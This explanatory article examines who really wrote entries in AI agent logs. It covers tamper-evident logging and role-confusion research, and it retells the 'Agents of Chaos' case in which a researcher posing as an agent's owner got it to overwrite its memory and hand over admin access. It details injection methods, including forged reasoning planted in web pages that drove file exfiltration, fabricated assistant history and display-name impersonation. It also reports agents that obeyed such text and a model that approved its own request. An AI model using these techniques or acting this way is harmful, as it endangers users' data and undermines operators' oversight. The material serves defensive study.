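# Impersonation and Forgery in AI Agent Logs: Can You Tell Who Wrote a Message?

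## Who writes an agent's message history, and what a log can prove

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing software or answering a shop's customers. The model only produces text. Another program, the harness, sends text to the model, carries out the actions the model requests, and usually writes the log, which is the stored record people use to find out what the agent did and who told it to. Each log entry has a label that marks it as an instruction from the operator (the person or organisation that deploys the agent and gives it standing instructions), a request from a user, the agent's own words, or the output of a tool.

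An auditor who wants to know who approved a payment will start from those labels, as will a company that wants to blame its software for the payment. The labels can be wrong in two ways. Operator impersonation occurs when the model or a later reader of the log mistakenly attributes words to the operator. Agent impersonation occurs when someone records or publishes words or actions as the agent's when the model did not produce them. Neither requires breaking into anything, because of the way agents run.

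### How the harness assembles the history

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) documents how message history is built in Codex, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's own computer. The harness adds the user's request to a list of items and sends the list to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something, such as run a command. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the list and sends the whole list again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model returns a message for the user. When the user replies, the harness sends the model all the earlier messages and tool calls, followed by the new message.

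Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, wrote the same loop out as an algorithm. Their subject is OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and extend with add-ons called skills, and a family of agents like it. The harness begins with a system prompt $p_s$, which holds the standing instructions, and a user prompt $p_u$, and puts them in a message list:

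$$M \leftarrow [p_s, p_u]$$

The harness then repeats a short cycle. It computes $x \leftarrow \text{LLM}(M)$, appends $x$ to $M$, and, if $x$ is a tool call, runs the tool and appends the result to $M$ as well. It stops when the task is complete or it reaches a step limit. The model is called only to compute $x$, and the harness does all the appending.

The model retains nothing of the conversation between calls. Anthropic's interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, according to *Using the Messages API*, so developers must send the full conversation with each request. OpenAI lets developers refer back to an earlier response, but Codex does not use this option. Bolin writes that this is partly to accommodate customers who have chosen "Zero Data Retention", under which OpenAI does not keep their data. Anthropic has a trial feature that holds a conversation on its servers, but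 a thread expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

The message history is the model's only record of what has happened so far, and the harness sends it again at each step. If the harness changes the history, the model has no other record to check it against. The provider (the company that runs the model) might in principle have kept a copy for comparison, but it keeps none for a customer with zero data retention.

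### One stream of text, divided by labels

The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how tags divide the sequence into roles, each with a degree of authority. System instructions outrank user messages. The model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. Text under the assistant tag counts as the model's own earlier output, which it should trust and continue. The tags are meant to stop prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction from someone with authority, but they do so imperfectly. In experiments, Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its tag.

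Even if models read the tags perfectly, a tag would still show only where the harness put the text. Codex ranks its roles, from most to least authority, as system, developer, user and assistant. Before the person at the keyboard types anything, the harness inserts up to four messages, two of which have the role "user". One collects standing instructions from several sources, and the other describes the current folder and the command shell. Anthropic's interface delivers the results of tool calls inside messages with the user role. In the OpenClaw-style loop, the user prompt is whatever event triggered the agent, which may be a timer.

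The operator's slot also mixes text from different sources. Pirch and colleagues define the system prompt as a function of the agent's identity files, long-term memory, session state, and the descriptions of its tools and installed skills. Third parties write many of those skills, and Pirch and colleagues cite a February 2026 count by the security service VirusTotal that found hundreds of malicious ones. All four agents of this family that Pirch and colleagues tested put trusted and untrusted data into one shared context. Text written by a stranger can therefore reach the model with the operator's authority without anyone forging a label.

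*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that whether someone counts as an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, not on what kind of entity they are. One person may be both. A Claude model that directs other Claude models counts as their operator or user, so an "operator" message may have no human author. The document also says Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It adds that operators mostly write in the system prompt but can also insert text into the conversation, and that they often don't follow the conversation as it happens. The person best placed to spot a false operator instruction is therefore usually absent when it arrives.

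The stored log may also differ from what the model received. Every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text for one call. When a Codex conversation approaches a set limit, the harness replaces the old history with a shorter list. In an early version, the model wrote a plain summary; now, according to Bolin, the list includes an encrypted item that an outsider cannot read. Anthropic lets operators mark a system message as valid for one turn only. According to Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*, the message stays in the list the harness sends, but the model no longer receives its text once a later user message exists. The user's view is different again, and in OpenClaw-style agents it depends on the channel and a verbosity setting. An investigator may therefore be unable to tell from any of these sources what text the model had received by step 40, even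 when everyone has been honest.

### A refund agent's log

Suppose a furniture shop deploys an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds. The log of one conversation has six lines.

| Line | Label | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | system (operator) | Standing instruction: refunds of up to $200 need no approval |
| 2 | user | A customer asks for $4,800 back on a cancelled order |
| 3 | system (operator) | The refund limit is now $5,000 |
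| 4 | assistant (agent) | Tool call: refund $4,800 to the customer's card |
| 5 | tool | The payment service has accepted the refund |
| 6 | assistant (agent) | Message to the customer that the money is on its way |

Taken at face value, the log shows that the agent followed its instructions. Line 3 is also normal. Anthropic recommends that operators use a system message to give new instructions partway through a conversation. When these conflict with earlier instructions, the later ones take precedence, even over the system prompt at the top, so line 3 replaces $200 with $5,000.

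Line 3 could still be false. The sentence about the new limit may have been in a note attached to the order, which the harness copied into a system message. In its guide for developers, Anthropic warns against this because it gives outside text the operator's authority. The mistake is easy to make because, for most models, Anthropic also advises developers to use a system message to pass on a follow-up that the user typed while the agent was busy. The advice is different for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Anthropic has trained these two models to resist injection through tool results, and they may ignore a system message that comes right after a tool result, even if the operator really sent it. An injection can also work without line 3, if the sentence stays in the customer's message or a tool result, correctly labelled, and the model mistakes its source and obeys it.

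Someone may also have stolen the operator's password and raised the limit through the shop's ordinary settings page. In that case, the harness accurately recorded the wording, label and time of what it received, but nothing in the six lines would show that someone other than the operator made the change.

A software fault could have the same result, for example by inserting a limit meant for testing or for another customer's session. Bolin mentions a fault of this general kind in Codex, where the harness listed certain tools in an inconsistent order from one request to the next. It only cost money, by causing cache misses, but it changed what the model received without anyone intending it.

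In the remaining cases, line 3 was true when the run took place but is false now. An employee with access to the file may have altered the figure, or the operator may have. If the shop had set the limit at $500 and the agent overpaid, the shop's manager could change $500 to $5,000 so that the accountants see an authorised refund instead of an agent that exceeded its limit. A manager who did set the limit at $5,000 and regrets it could delete line 3, so that the agent seems to have ignored its limit. The manager's edit is technically no different from the employee's, but it is harder to catch because the person who would normally vouch for the log has falsified it.

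The reverse case concerns lines 4 and 6. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude" and that they can write these messages themselves. Developers have good reasons to do so, such as giving the model examples of the answers they want or carrying over a conversation from another system. Claude 4.5 and earlier models also accept a prefill, an opening that a person writes for the model's next reply. In Anthropic's example, the person writes "The answer is (", the model adds the letter C, and the developer's code joins the two. If the log records the joined text, a single line under the agent's label has two authors. Newer Claude models reject prefills, but developers can still write earlier assistant messages for them, with the partial exception that altering the history invalidates the signed "thinking" blocks that the model produced after the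 altered point.

An employee of the furniture shop could thus pay a friend $4,800 by hand and enter line 4 as the agent's. Someone could also invent an assistant message to steer the model's next reply. Ye and colleagues list this as a known attack. The attacker fakes a history in which the model has already complied, and the model treats the fake text as its own and complies again.

### Four questions about an entry

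It helps to ask four things separately about any line in a log.

- Who wrote it?
- Has it changed since?
- Is anything missing around it, such as a later line in which the operator withdrew the new limit?
- Did the recorded action happen? Line 5 is the harness's note of the payment service's reply, and the money may or may not have moved.

The answer to one of these questions doesn't tell you the answers to the others. In the stolen password case, the log is unaltered and complete and the refund went through, but an impostor wrote line 3. When the manager deletes line 3, every remaining line is true, but the log is incomplete. Cryptographers have tools for most of these questions, and much confusion about "tamper-proof" logs comes from applying a tool to the wrong question.

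### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short, fixed-length value that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can find a different text with the same fingerprint. Anyone who recorded the fingerprint of line 3 on the day of the refund can later check whether the line has changed. The fingerprint doesn't show who wrote the line, because anyone can compute it.

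A hash chain extends this to a sequence. Each entry's fingerprint covers the entry's own content together with the fingerprint of the entry before. A toy version, small enough to check by hand, uses only the dollar amount $x_i$ in each entry:

$$h_i = (31 \cdot h_{i-1} + x_i) \bmod 997, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

Here "mod 997" means the remainder after division by 997. The example uses three entries from the refund log, in the version where the shop really set the limit at $500 and someone later changes it to $5,000.

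| Entry | Original amount | Stored fingerprint | Amount after the edit | Recomputed fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator sets a limit | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2. Operator changes the limit | 500 | 718 | 5,000 | 233 |
| 3. Agent issues a refund | 4,800 | 139 | 4,800 | 59 |

If the editor changes only the amount, a checker who recomputes entry 2 gets 233 where the log has 718. If the editor also replaces 718 with 233, entry 2 passes, but entry 3 depends on it, so the checker gets 59 for entry 3 where the log has 139. The checker can also detect that entry 2 was deleted, because entry 3 would then come out as 33 instead of 139.

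But the editor can also overwrite 139 with 59. The whole chain is then consistent, and a checker who has only the file will pass it. A computer can make the same repair quickly even in a log of a million entries. Whoever controls the entire chain can rebuild it from any point onwards, since the recipe is public and contains no secret.

A rebuilt chain can be detected if someone other than the forger holds a copy of the original's last fingerprint. Suppose the payment service had stored the number 139 alongside the refund. The rewritten chain ends in 59, so comparing the two numbers would reveal the forgery. One number is enough for a log of any length because it depends on every entry before it. The copy must date from before the edit, and it doesn't protect entries added later. Without an outside copy, someone can also cut entries off the end of the chain, and the shorter chain will still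 verify.

(The toy function is itself a poor one. Change $500 to $5,485 and every fingerprint stays the same, because the two amounts differ by a multiple of 997. Real hash functions exist to make such substitutes impossible to find.)

### Keeping an untrusted machine's log

The problem of a writer who controls the log is much older than AI agents. The standard starting points, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) and *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009), address tampering by different parties.

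*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998, conference version) describes a way to protect log entries written before an intruder takes over the machine. An untrusted machine keeps the log and starts with a secret key shared with a trusted machine, which it contacts only occasionally. It adds each entry to a hash chain and uses the current key to compute a message authentication code, a checksum that nobody can produce without the key. Then it hashes the key to get the next one and erases the old one. Because the hash cannot be reversed, an intruder who takes over after entry 100 finds the key for entry 101 but cannot recover the earlier keys, so he cannot rebuild entries 1 to 100 the way the editor rebuilt the toy chain. The trusted machine knows the first key, so it can derive all the others and check every entry. The untrusted machine also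 writes a special closing entry so that the trusted machine can detect a log that was cut short. An intruder who arrives after the log is closed cannot forge this entry.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an intruder controls the logging machine, it "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". Cryptographic methods can't prevent deletion either; they can only make it detectable the next time the trusted machine checks the log. These methods would be unnecessary, they note, if the logging machine always had a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it could send each entry as it was made. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose, since paper is hard to alter remotely.

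For an AI agent, the scheme would help against somebody who breaks into the harness partway through a run. It helps much less against an operator who has controlled the harness from the start, because the operator can secretly keep the keys that the program is supposed to erase. The check on the operator is again a value stored elsewhere. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines cross-link their logs, each recording the other's latest chain value in its own, so that anyone who rewrites one log has to explain why it no longer matches the value in the other.

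Crosby and Wallach make the harsher assumption that the logger itself is dishonest. In their design, clients produce events, a logger stores them, and auditors check the logger. After each new event, the logger must sign a commitment, which is a fingerprint of the whole log so far, and the client immediately passes it to the auditors. An auditor can then demand proof that a particular event is in the log, or that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged. Without the second proof, a dishonest logger could roll back the log, start a new branch and show different people different histories, each internally consistent.

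With a simple chain, these proofs are long. Crosby and Wallach instead used a Merkle tree, which hashes the fingerprints of events together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single root. To prove that an event is under the root, the logger needs to send only the neighbouring fingerprints along the path from the event to the root, which has about 27 levels for 80 million events. For a log of that size, their prototype returned a 3 KB proof, while a classic chain might need an 800 MB trace.

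They write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", and this also applies to agents. If whoever runs the logger knows that no one will check an entry, they can alter it without being caught. Their design also depends on a client that is separate from the logger and keeps its own record of what it submitted. A typical agent harness is both the client and the logger. If it issues a refund and never logs it, no outsider holds a commitment that could reveal the omission.

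### Signatures, timestamps, public logs and attestation

Showing who wrote an entry requires a secret that only the writer has. A digital signature is a value computed from a text with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. It shows that the holder of the secret key approved exactly these bytes. A message authentication code is weaker evidence in a dispute between two parties, because the checker has the same key and could have produced the code himself. If the shop's manager signed every change to the limit, a line 3 that came from an order note, a stray test value or an employee's edit would lack a valid signature. But if the key was stored behind the stolen password, the thief could sign the false line and the signature would be valid. Signatures also don't stop the manager from changing an old entry later, because he can sign the new version.

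A timestamp from an independent party partly closes that gap. The party receives a fingerprint, or hash, of the text, adds the time and signs the two together, which proves that the text existed by then. In October 2014, Sandy Harris asked a cryptography mailing list what could help when lawyers attack the credibility of log files. One reply in the thread, *Auditable logs?*, suggested publishing a hash of the data widely or using an online timestamping service. If the manager changes $500 to $5,000 a month later, he can only get a timestamp from that later month for the changed version. But a more careful forger can have both versions timestamped on the original day and later present whichever one suits him.

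Publishing all the fingerprints in one place removes that option. An append-only public log is a list that anyone can read and from which nobody, including its keeper, can remove an entry without detection. Crosby and Wallach's proofs make this workable. Nordberg (2014), in *Auditable logs?*, answered Harris by pointing to their paper and to its use in Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates websites use to identify themselves. If the shop had to publish a fingerprint for each state of its refund log, two rival versions of line 3 would both be visible. An outsider could also see if a listed entry had been removed. The public log would still not reveal an event that the harness never recorded.

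Remote attestation can help with that last problem. A chip or another trusted component takes the fingerprint of a program as it starts and signs it, so that someone elsewhere can confirm which program is running. If reviewers have read that version of the harness and confirmed that it logs every tool call, they have some reason to believe that nothing is missing. Attestation doesn't show whether the inputs are honest, and an attested harness will still record a thief's instruction as the operator's. The hardware must also resist tampering by its owner. Crosby and Wallach point out that this kind of security depends on protecting the equipment from an attacker with complete physical access, which an operator who runs the agent on his own machines has. A company's statement that its records are complete rests only on the company's word, though it is sometimes presented as attestation.

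None of these techniques can show whether a recorded action happened when the harness wrote the only record of it. A harness can hash, sign and timestamp the sentence "the payment service has accepted the refund" whether or not it is true. In the Hearsay study, which compared an agent's log with a second record of the same run, the harness's own hash chain verified entries that were false. Checking line 5 requires an outside ledger, which is a record written by a process that the harness does not control. For a refund, that is the payment service's own record of the day's transactions. If it shows that $4,800 left the shop's account, the refund was real, but it can't show who wrote line 3.

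## Experiments on whether models know who is speaking

Hashes, signatures and outside ledgers protect the record of a run, but they don't affect how the model reads its message history during the run. Ye and colleagues tested how easily a model mistakes who wrote a piece of text, even when the labels are correct, and examined the internals of several models to find out why. They call the failure "role confusion", in which the model treats text that imitates a role as having that role's authority, whatever its label.

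Their experiments involve the model's reasoning, a role that the refund log did not have. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or call a tool, and this text has its own label. A model has to rely on its earlier reasoning to avoid working everything out again at each step, so someone who can pass off text as that reasoning gains more than someone who imitates a user.

### How a role probe works

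A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts one property from these numbers. Ye and colleagues wanted to use a probe to identify which role the model assigns to a token.

Ordinary conversations are poor data for training a probe to detect role labels, because text under different labels also differs in style. Text under the user label tends to be questions, and text under the reasoning label sounds like someone thinking aloud. A probe could do well just by detecting questions, so researchers couldn't tell from its accuracy whether it had learned anything about labels.

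Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of ordinary web text for each model and wrapped every passage in each of five labels: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. This produced about 1,250 sequences, or 1.28 million tokens. The five copies of a passage contain the same words, so the probe can't use subject or style to tell them apart and must rely on the label's effect on the activations. The researchers discarded the activations of the label tokens, which would have revealed the label, and added filler text where a passage's position could also have revealed it.

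The classifier is a multinomial logistic regression. For a token with activations $h$, it computes a weighted sum for each role and converts the sums into probabilities:

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{s} e^{w_s \cdot h + b_s}}$$

Here $r$ is the role being scored, $s$ runs over all the roles, and training sets the weights $w$ and $b$. The probability for the reasoning role is the token's reasoning score, which Ye and colleagues call "CoTness", after "chain of thought". The user, assistant, tool and system scores are defined the same way. The researchers accepted a probe only if it succeeded on both new web text and real, correctly labelled conversations, although its training data contained no such conversations.

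### One conversation under three sets of labels

They first applied the probes to a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download. With the correct labels, the average reasoning score was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's text and 5% for the model's answers.

Next, they removed all the labels. The reasoning passages still averaged 83%, which suggests that the score didn't depend on labels alone. Finally, they labelled the whole conversation as user text. The reasoning passages scored 85% again, and their average user score was 2%.

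The words were the same each time, so the last two results can't come from a reasoning label. The passages' style must move the activations in the same direction as the label does, strongly enough to outweigh a contradictory label.

Ye and colleagues first ran the test on a single gardening conversation, then repeated it with 200 conversations and four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They put the users' messages under the tool label, the label a stranger's command carries when an agent reads it on a web page. The user scores stayed between 76% and 88%, and the tool scores never passed 20%. Relabeling had even less effect on text in the style of the model's own answers, which kept an assistant score between 85% and 98% under the tool label. A stranger's text can therefore register with an agent as a user's words or as its own earlier words.

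Ye and colleagues' conclusion that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the activations, is somewhat stronger than their data support. On gpt-oss-20b, the tool label lowered the user score from 99.7% to 87.6%, so the label had a weak effect. A linear probe can also miss information that a model stores in some other form. Still, a boundary this weak is of little use for security.

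### Forged reasoning in a web page

To find out whether the confusion affects what agents do, Ye and colleagues gave an agent a command shell and a file of secrets, and asked it to summarise a web page. They used 100 Wikipedia articles, each in two versions. Both versions hid a command to send the file to an outside server, and one also hid a paragraph of forged reasoning, in the model's own style, which concluded that the upload was allowed. In the transcript they print, the user warns the agent not to execute commands from the page. They used a second language model to count every attempt to send the file in the transcripts, whether or not the upload worked.

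With the command alone, the agents tried to send the file in 0–2% of runs, except for gpt-oss-20b, which tried in 26%. With the forged reasoning added, the rate rose to 56–70% for all the models. The page arrived as tool output in both versions. When the researchers ran their probes on such attacks, the forged paragraph had an average reasoning score of 84%. The command had a user score of 51% and a tool score of 33%.

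Chat experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that the forged paragraph's style may have mattered more than its argument for the upload. They used 313 harmful requests that six OpenAI models almost always refuse. Adding forged reasoning raised the average success rate to about 60%, and justifications that no sensible reader would accept worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). When a language model rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but dropping the imitated style, average success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, replacing one common two-word phrase cut the success rate by 19 percentage points.

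The attack's success rate varied widely across the models, all from 2025. It worked more than 80% of the time on the gpt-oss models and o4-mini, but only 17–52% of the time on the GPT-5 family. On three models from other companies, GLM-4.6, Kimi-K2 and MiniMax-M2, it worked 74–92% of the time.

### Does the confusion cause the obedience?

If role confusion explains these attacks, the scores should predict which ones succeed. The test covered 626 chat attempts with forged reasoning, some in the imitated style and some rewritten. The success rate rose from 9% in the group with the lowest reasoning scores to 90% in the group with the highest.

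For ordinary injections, which contain no forged reasoning, the researchers varied the user score by placing one fixed command in 212 different templates. Some templates presented the command as coming from the user, some presented it as coming from a tool, and others gave no source. In 1,000 attempts against an agent running gpt-oss-20b, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest user scores to 70% in the group with the highest. The score depends only on the input, so it is available before the model starts its reply.

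A probe shows only correlation. A template that makes a command look like a user's may also make it clearer, or less like an attack the model saw in training, so something other than the user score might be causing the model's behavior.

Ye and colleagues have two answers. First, they deliberately lowered the forged reasoning's average reasoning score from 79% to 29% by rewriting it, and the success rate fell too. Second, they ran a logistic regression on the agent attempts, controlling for the role each template claimed. The user score still had a coefficient of 6.01 (standard error 1.30). On that estimate, among templates that claim the same role, raising the user score by ten percentage points multiplies the odds of success by $e^{0.601}$, or about 1.8.

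This is good evidence, but Russinovich (2026) points out in *CounterSteer* that the experiments changed only the model's input text. Rewriting a paragraph changes many things inside a model at once. A more direct test keeps the text the same and changes the activations.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Readable Before Actionable*, mainly on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small and fairly old open model. They define a command's role by the user's task rather than by its label. A command is an instruction if the user wants it carried out, and data if the user only wants, say, a summary of the note that contains it. A probe could tell the two apart even when formatting gave no clue. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random instruction higher than a random piece of data, was 0.924, where 0.5 is guesswork.

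They then took 100 pairs of requests, each with one request that needed a weather tool and one that needed a calculator. They transplanted activations from one request to the other, but only the part that lies along the direction separating instructions from data. In layers 18 to 22, this switched the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of pairs. Transplanting everything except that part switched it in only 4–7%.

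This result shows that the choice of tool is sensitive to this direction. It doesn't show that the model uses the direction to decide whom to obey, because both requests in each pair really came from the user, so there was no difference in role to transplant. Tests with actual attacks gave mixed results. On a set of simple injection tasks, an edit along the role direction lowered attack success from 46% to 26%. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated agent tasks, it left attack success close to the baseline of 34.6%. Editing along another direction, which the researchers derived by comparing hijacked runs with runs in which the model resisted, lowered it to 21.2%.

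Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, reproduced the prediction result on gpt-oss-20b, but on Qwen3-30B he found that the role signal did not predict whether the model followed an injection. Ye and colleagues had shown that writing style outweighs labels in Qwen3-30B too, but gpt-oss-20b was the only model on which they tested whether confusion predicts an injection's success. A model may therefore misread a label without this determining what it does. The causal account is well supported for gpt-oss-20b but doubtful as a general law. The behavioural results, in which agents obeyed text under the tool label, don't depend on that account.

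### Newer models and training on instruction priority

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the company Operant AI, tried role probes on two open models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They ran 2,000 attacks on each model and measured how well the probe separated the attacks from 1,000 harmless texts. On Qwen, the AUROC was 0.822 for attacks that succeeded and 0.631 for those that failed. On Gemma, the figures were 0.802 and 0.757. Successful attacks stood out more, as role confusion predicts, though only slightly on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey's test is related to Ye and colleagues' but does not repeat it, because it measures resemblance to system text instead of user text. They also warn that differences in wording, length or type of attack might explain the pattern.

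In the same study, a detector trained to detect injections did better on failed attacks than on successful ones. This fits Ye and colleagues' further claim that current models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, and seldom by recognising that a command's source has no authority. Recognising an attack doesn't always help, though. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Dong and colleagues on 634 turns in which a probe had correctly flagged an injection in Qwen3-8B. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly acknowledged the risk but took no defensive action. Role confusion probably doesn't explain those cases, since the model had identified the risk.

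Outside researchers can't run these probes on closed models because they don't have access to the activations, so the evidence on those models is behavioural and less detailed. In a June 2026 update, Ye and colleagues write that the leading closed models now mostly resist forged reasoning, but they give no rate. They think these models have learned to distrust text that reads like reasoning, including their own, and still don't perceive roles correctly. They also cite a May 2026 paper in which automated attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25% of the time against GPT-5.4, and they expect skilled people to do better. These rates come from different attacks, so they can't be compared with the earlier 56–70% to measure progress. Developers have also made their own tests harder. According to the update, they now mainly use attacks that adapt to the model's responses,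 for example with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

Training models to rank instructions by role can reduce the problem. *IH-Challenge* (2026), a training dataset, ranks system, developer and user messages in the same order as Codex and puts tool results last. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes training on artificial conflicts between instructions. The model learns to treat the higher-ranking instruction as a function and the lower-ranking one as its input, so a program can check whether the answer is right. The paper reports that this training significantly improves how well models respect the ranking in realistic use, even though the exercises look little like realistic tasks.

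Ranking roles by authority only helps when the model identifies the roles correctly. A model that always puts users above tools will still follow instructions in a tool result that it mistakes for a user's message. Ye and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, which found that models fine-tuned to separate roles may learn to rely on a text's position instead of telling the roles apart.

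Operators who run an open model themselves can also change its activations. Russinovich's defence shifts the activations of every tool result away from a direction that he links to obeying injections. On AgentDojo, it lowered the attack success rate from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9% across five open models, which kept 93–100% of their normal performance on harmless tasks. Operators have to fit the defence to each model separately, and they can't use it on a closed model that they access through an API.

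### The refund log with every label correct

In one version of the furniture shop's case, the sentence about a $5,000 limit stays in the order note, correctly labelled as tool output, and the model obeys it. The log is complete and unaltered, so a hash chain or a timestamp would verify. The log proves that the note was in the message history before the model requested the payment, but not which text the model was following. An auditor who relies on the labels may dismiss the note, since tool output has no authority to change a limit, and conclude that the agent overrode its operator unprompted.

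The agent's recorded reasoning may not correct this impression. In the attacks with forged reasoning, the model adopted the forged conclusion and argued from it in its own words. A log would accurately label that argument as reasoning, because the model did write it. Ye and colleagues also argue, but haven't measured, that if models learn to distrust their own reasoning, it will become a less reliable explanation of what they do next.

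The tool label doesn't prove that the model was wrong to obey, either. The shop may have told the agent to apply whatever terms the order note contains. Russinovich leaves such cases of delegated authority out of his defence because following the note is then arguably correct. He also describes attacks that change only a detail of a legitimate action, such as the amount of a refund the agent would have made anyway. He found no usable signal of these attacks with his probes in the activations over the untrusted text, and the signal appeared only as the model wrote out the value.

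The model can also fail to recognise a genuine operator instruction. Ye and colleagues placed a correctly labelled system message 100 tokens into a sequence, and gpt-oss-20b gave it a system score of only 5%. Unlabelled text at the start scored close to 100%. In 160 conflicts between a system instruction and a user instruction, the ratio of system score to user score predicted which one the model would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for text length. If the shop did raise the limit in line 3, partway through the conversation, a model like this might not treat the change as the operator's. The log would then show an agent refusing a refund that its operator had authorised.

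Models can confuse speakers even when no outsider is involved. According to Ye and colleagues, Claude models sometimes write text that sounds like a user's command and later treat it as a real one. An agent that needs a person's permission before spending money could approve its own request this way. The labels do help here, because an auditor who looks for the approval will find it under "assistant" and can see that no user gave it.

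The labels offer no such help with the order note. If the shop uses an open model and has kept the exact text that the model received, an investigator can run a role probe afterwards, because the probe needs only the input. A high user score would make the note a likely cause but wouldn't prove it, since about 30% of the attempts on gpt-oss-20b failed even in the group with the highest scores. The investigator could also replay the conversation many times with and without the note, and compare how often the model pays. For a closed model, only the provider can examine the activations. Forged reasoning may also remain in a saved conversation until the harness loads it again, so the payment may come days or weeks after the forgery. To avoid relying on the model's judgement, the shop can have separate software check a signature on any change to the limit before money leaves the account.

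## A test in which a stranger posed as an agent's owner

An agent on a chat platform may receive messages from many people, and the label "user" doesn't distinguish its owner from a stranger. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a researcher copied the name of an agent's owner (the paper's word for the operator).

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents built on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant whose loop Pirch and colleagues described. The agents could send email, run shell commands and talk to people on Discord, a chat platform divided into channels. The agent in this test, Ash, used the open model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher called Chris.

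An OpenClaw agent can edit the text files that hold its name, standing instructions and long-term memory. If a stranger persuades the agent to rewrite them, the changes remain after the conversation ends.

Ash also gave the owner's word a lot of weight. In another test, a researcher pressed Ash to leave a Discord server, and Ash spent over an hour promising to go. Chris then told Ash that the server was Ash's own, and Ash stayed. Strangers could get some things without impersonating anyone. For example, Ash gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who claimed to be in a hurry. The impersonation test, Case Study 8 in the paper, began with requests that Ash had refused.

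### Two attempts under the same name

A researcher repeatedly asked Ash, an AI agent, for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Each Discord account has a user ID that stays the same when the display name changes. Ash detected that the ID didn't match Chris's and refused again.

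The researcher kept the name and opened a new private channel with Ash. This time Ash accepted them as its owner without further checks. According to Shapira and colleagues, it went along with a system shutdown, the deletion of its memory and instruction files, a change of name and a transfer of administrator access. The researcher made the transfer by adding instructions to Ash's context that affected whom it would treat as its administrator.

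Shapira and colleagues' accounts of what Ash did differ in places. They write in the paper's summary that Ash complied with the shutdown, but in a caption that it began preparing one. They write in the main text that Ash deleted its files, but in a caption that it modified them, and they label the published session log "files overwritten".

The edit history is evidence that at least the main memory file was overwritten. Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026), part of the study's website, compares a version from February 4 with two that Ash wrote ten minutes apart during the attack. In the last one, the agent is called "Amber" and the attacker still controls the contents. Ash got its old name back in a separate recovery session, but the log of that session contains no overwrite of the memory file. Someone may have restored the file by other means, which would not appear in a record of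 the agent's own edits. The date of the attack is uncertain because the website labels the Discord log February 10, while the dashboard puts the attack on February 11.

### Why the user ID helped only once

A user ID is useful only if there is another ID to compare it with. In the first channel, Ash could compare it with the ID on earlier messages, because the same account had just been asking questions under a different name. The new channel had no earlier messages. Ash's standing instructions apparently identified the owner by name only, since Shapira and colleagues suggest adding his user ID. They write that Ash relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the conversation. This resembles Ye and colleagues' finding that models rely on how a text sounds, although nobody examined Ash's activations.

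Ash's suspicion didn't carry over to the new channel either. It existed only in the first channel's message history, and the harness started the private channel with a new history. Ash might have seen a warning in the new conversation if it had written one in its memory files before the second attempt.

Adding the owner's user ID to the instructions would let Ash compare it with the sender's ID in every Discord channel. Shapira and colleagues call this a partial fix, because other platforms may not offer a stable ID. Keeping the ID in a file that the agent can edit is also a problem, because anyone who gets the agent to rewrite the file by some other route can replace the owner's ID with their own. The researchers conclude that agents remain open to this kind of attack if they rely on a presented identity instead of cryptographic or multi-factor proof.

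The impersonation succeeded once, against one agent. Shapira and colleagues were looking for a counterexample and didn't estimate how often such an impersonation works. Their setup went against OpenClaw's security recommendations, which say that untrusted people shouldn't have direct access to an agent's channels. They had also removed the default limits on tools, so the damage may have been greater than in an ordinary installation.

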